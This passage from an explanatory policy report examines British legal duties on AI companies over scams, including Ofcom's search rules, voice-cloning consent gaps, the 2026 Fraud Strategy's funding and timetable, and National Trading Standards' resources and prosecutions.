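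### What the law asks of AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the use of their models for fraud, and both publish occasional reports on accounts they have closed for misuse, including some run by scammers. These reports cover only the misuse that the companies noticed and chose to describe, so they cannot show how many scams involved their models. A criminal who loses one account can also try another product.

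The clearest British legal duty applies to AI search. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* lists ChatGPT Search alongside Google Search and Bing, so OpenAI will have to follow the advertising code for it. Within ChatGPT, the rules apply only to the search function, according to *OSA categorisation*, a note on the register by the law firm Slaughter and May.

The advertising code would not have covered the links to fake Russell & Bromley shops, because nobody paid for them and Ofcom's proposals exclude unpaid search results. The Act's duties on fraudulent content already apply to search services, so OpenAI has some legal responsibility for such results.

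Companies that make voice cloning or video software face far fewer requirements. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to supply software knowing that it is designed for fraud, but most of these tools have honest uses. The Fraud Strategy sets out plans for the government to work with technology companies on making AI models more secure. It does not propose requiring companies to verify customers or check that the owner of a voice has agreed to its cloning. A consent check would make the direct debit scam harder at a stage where the victim can do nothing, although criminals could switch to software without one.

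The government's other main answer to deepfakes is detection. In January 2026 it hosted a Microsoft-supported challenge for technical experts, and it is developing a framework for testing detection tools on fake documents and voices as well as video. Independent testing would be useful because many detectors did badly on unfamiliar fakes.

### The Fraud Strategy's money and dates

The government published the strategy in March 2026 and committed over £250 million to it for 2026 to 2029. Of this, £31 million is for an Online Crime Centre, run by the Home Office and the NCA with the City of London Police. The centre was due to begin work in April 2026. Its staff are to combine data from police, intelligence agencies, banks, telephone companies and technology firms, then use it to block calls, freeze accounts and take down websites.

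A scam that starts with a Facebook advert and ends with a bank transfer leaves evidence with several companies, none of which sees all of it. The centre could deal with this weakness, but companies remain unsure what they may legally share. The Home Office sought views on this uncertainty when it published the strategy.

By December 2026 the work on advertising was on the strategy's schedule, though years behind the original one. Ofcom had consulted in the summer as planned, and it was considering the responses, according to Business Quarter's *Technology platforms face renewed fraud scrutiny* (2026). The main dates still to come are:

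- early 2027, for the advertising industry's report to ministers;
- mid-2027 at the latest, for Ofcom's final decisions on scam adverts;
- October 2027, when cryptocurrency firms will need authorisation from the FCA.

Many fake investment schemes take payment in cryptocurrency. Authorisation will give the FCA more control over cryptocurrency exchanges operating in Britain, but it will not by itself extend the bank refund rules to their customers.

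Hoult and Lewis acknowledged the new data sharing but saw no other meaningful action to make platforms accountable. That criticism is harsh, given the strategy's dozens of measures, including a threat of new advertising laws, but they have a point about platforms. The main legal duty comes from an Act passed in 2023, and the strategy contains nothing to speed it up.

### Trading standards' resources and results

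The National Trading Standards report lists £22.5 million in funding for 2025–26. The Department for Business and Trade provided £13.3 million of this for serious and cross-border consumer protection. Most of the rest was for specific areas, such as tobacco, vapes, animal feed, and estate and letting agents. The Home Office and the National Economic Crime Centre gave £200,000 for support and research on scams, less than 1% of the total. The Fraud Strategy promises extra money for posts in the NTS Scams Team but doesn't give an amount.

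During the year, NTS's work led to 60 convictions and prison sentences totalling almost 153 years. NTS says it dealt with £329 million of harm to consumers and businesses, and has achieved £11.77 of "impact" for every £1 spent since 2014. These are its own estimates and include the value of seized tobacco and vapes, so they are a poor measure of its success against online fraud.

The eCrime Team recorded 125,321 takedowns and other interventions against websites and social media accounts during the year. Almost 97% of them came between July and September 2025, and only 322 came between January and March 2026, so the annual total is a poor guide to the team's usual pace. The team started three investigations during the year and had seven running at the end.

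NTS's national and regional teams opened 41 investigations. In the same year, Citizens Advice passed on 304,058 complaints about possible breaches of the law, or about 7,400 for each new investigation. This ratio exaggerates the gap, because councils run their own cases and one investigation can cover thousands of complaints. Even so, most people who report a fake shop are unlikely to see it investigated.

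This fits Davies's complaint that trading standards teams are under-resourced, although Davies was talking mainly about councils, whose staff and budgets are not in the NTS accounts. There are also signs of a skills problem, as NTS is setting up a team to help councils with online investigations. It hoped the team would start in summer 2026. NTS has also asked for direct access to Report Fraud's data, which would let officers connect complaints that are now held in separate systems.

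### Whether anyone has been prosecuted

None of the cases that the eCrime Team concluded in 2025–26 centred on AI, and the summaries of sentencings that NTS published up to early November 2026 don't mention it. The closest case involved two men, both within the jurisdiction of the British courts, whose company ran more than 40 misleading websites for paying road charges such as the Dartford Crossing. The sites took over £2.25 million. One man received two years and three months in prison and the other a suspended sentence.

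The police may have brought cases that don't appear in NTS's records. Some prosecutions could also have involved AI without anyone mentioning it, because prosecutors don't have to prove how the defendant made a fake.

For shops that do appear to use AI, NTS has concentrated on takedowns. In 2025–26, the eCrime Team dealt with many overseas sites posing as British boutiques. In one case, websites with almost the same name as a genuine hearing aid supplier in Herefordshire were selling much cheaper devices, and the supplier was getting the complaints. The trader behind them ignored the council until the eCrime Team had two websites removed. After the council intervened again, the trader complied with the law without court action.
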